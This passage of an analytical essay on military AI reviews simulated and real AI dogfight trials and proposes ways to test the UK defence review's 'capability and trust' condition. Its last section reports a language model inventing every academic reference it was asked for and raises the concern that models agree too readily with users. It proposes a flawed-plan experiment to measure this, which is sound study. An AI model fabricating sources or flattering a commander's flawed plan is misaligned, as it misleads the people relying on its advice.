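In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, eight teams entered software that flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced US Air Force pilot 5–0. The result disproved any claim that software could not beat a trained pilot in a simulated gun duel.

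The conditions were narrow. The software received its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to work out from its sensors. Each duel had two aircraft and no missiles. The software also took head-on shots that pilots avoid in training because they risk a collision. Five wins are also a small sample, since a pilot with a 45% chance of winning each duel would lose five in a row about 5% of the time.

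DARPA then moved from the simulator to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. Over 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to the flight-critical software. The series ended with dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the X-62A's safety pilots did not need to take over. The dogfights were good evidence that software could manoeuvre a real fighter close to another one while obeying safety rules, but not that it fought better than a pilot, because DARPA did not say who had won. The 21 flights are also not 21 trials of one system, because the software kept changing.

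In 2025, Sweden's Saab and Germany's Helsing tested software called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter. The software manoeuvred the jet for long-range combat, including against another real aircraft, and told the pilot when to fire. That December, an uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a jet-powered target drone over Australia with an air-to-air missile while people in another aircraft supervised it.

Each of these trials made the test more realistic in one respect, but none pitted uncrewed aircraft against an opponent free to jam them, deceive them and shoot back. A sceptic can still claim that software will not win such a fight by a given date, but can no longer say that AI will never fly a fighter in combat manoeuvres. Dear can cite the trials as progress towards AI that controls all types of vehicle. They are weaker support for an order of crewless fighters in 2030, because a buyer would want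 to know how often the software loses.

### "Necessary levels of capability and trust"

The British government's Strategic Defence Review contains a condition that nobody can test. It refers to AI and autonomy reaching "the necessary levels of capability and trust". A Royal Navy doctor asks what this means in the Wavell Room essay *Bullshit & Botshit*. The phrase does not identify a task, a threshold or a person who decides, so an enthusiast could declare tomorrow that AI had met the condition and an opponent could still deny it in 2045.

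Capability is the easier half to define, as long as officials define it separately for each job. Suppose the navy wants uncrewed vessels to patrol without an escort. It could require 300 week-long missions on one version of the software, with no vessel needing rescue. Twenty vessels could complete them in 15 weeks. By the rule of three, the failure rate would be below about 1% a week, or at most about 8% over a sixty-day patrol if the risk does not grow with time at sea. Ministers could then debate whether 8% was acceptable for a vessel with nobody aboard, though they would certainly want a lower figure before letting it fire torpedoes.

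Trust is harder to test because it involves people as well as machines. The analyst whose chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo trusted the software too much, and an officer who ignores a correct warning trusts it too little. The navy could measure both errors by giving officers a mixture of correct and incorrect recommendations, then counting how often they accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. It should do this under time pressure, because an officer with an hour to check a recommendation may behave very differently from one with 20 seconds.

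The Wavell Room essay also claims that AI will never be the awkward but correct junior who tells a senior officer that the plan is wrong, because it produces the text most likely to follow from the question. The writer reached this conclusion after asking a leading language model for academic references in 2025 and finding that every one was false. Mollick's experience suggests that invented references are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but models may still agree too readily with their users. Researchers could test this by writing 200 plans, planting a serious flaw in half of them, and presenting each one to the AI and to a group of junior officers as the commander's favourite. They would count how often the AI and the officers objected to the flawed plans and to the sound ones. If the AI found more of the flaws than the officers did, without raising more false alarms, the writer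 would have to give up the claim or explain what else the awkward junior does.
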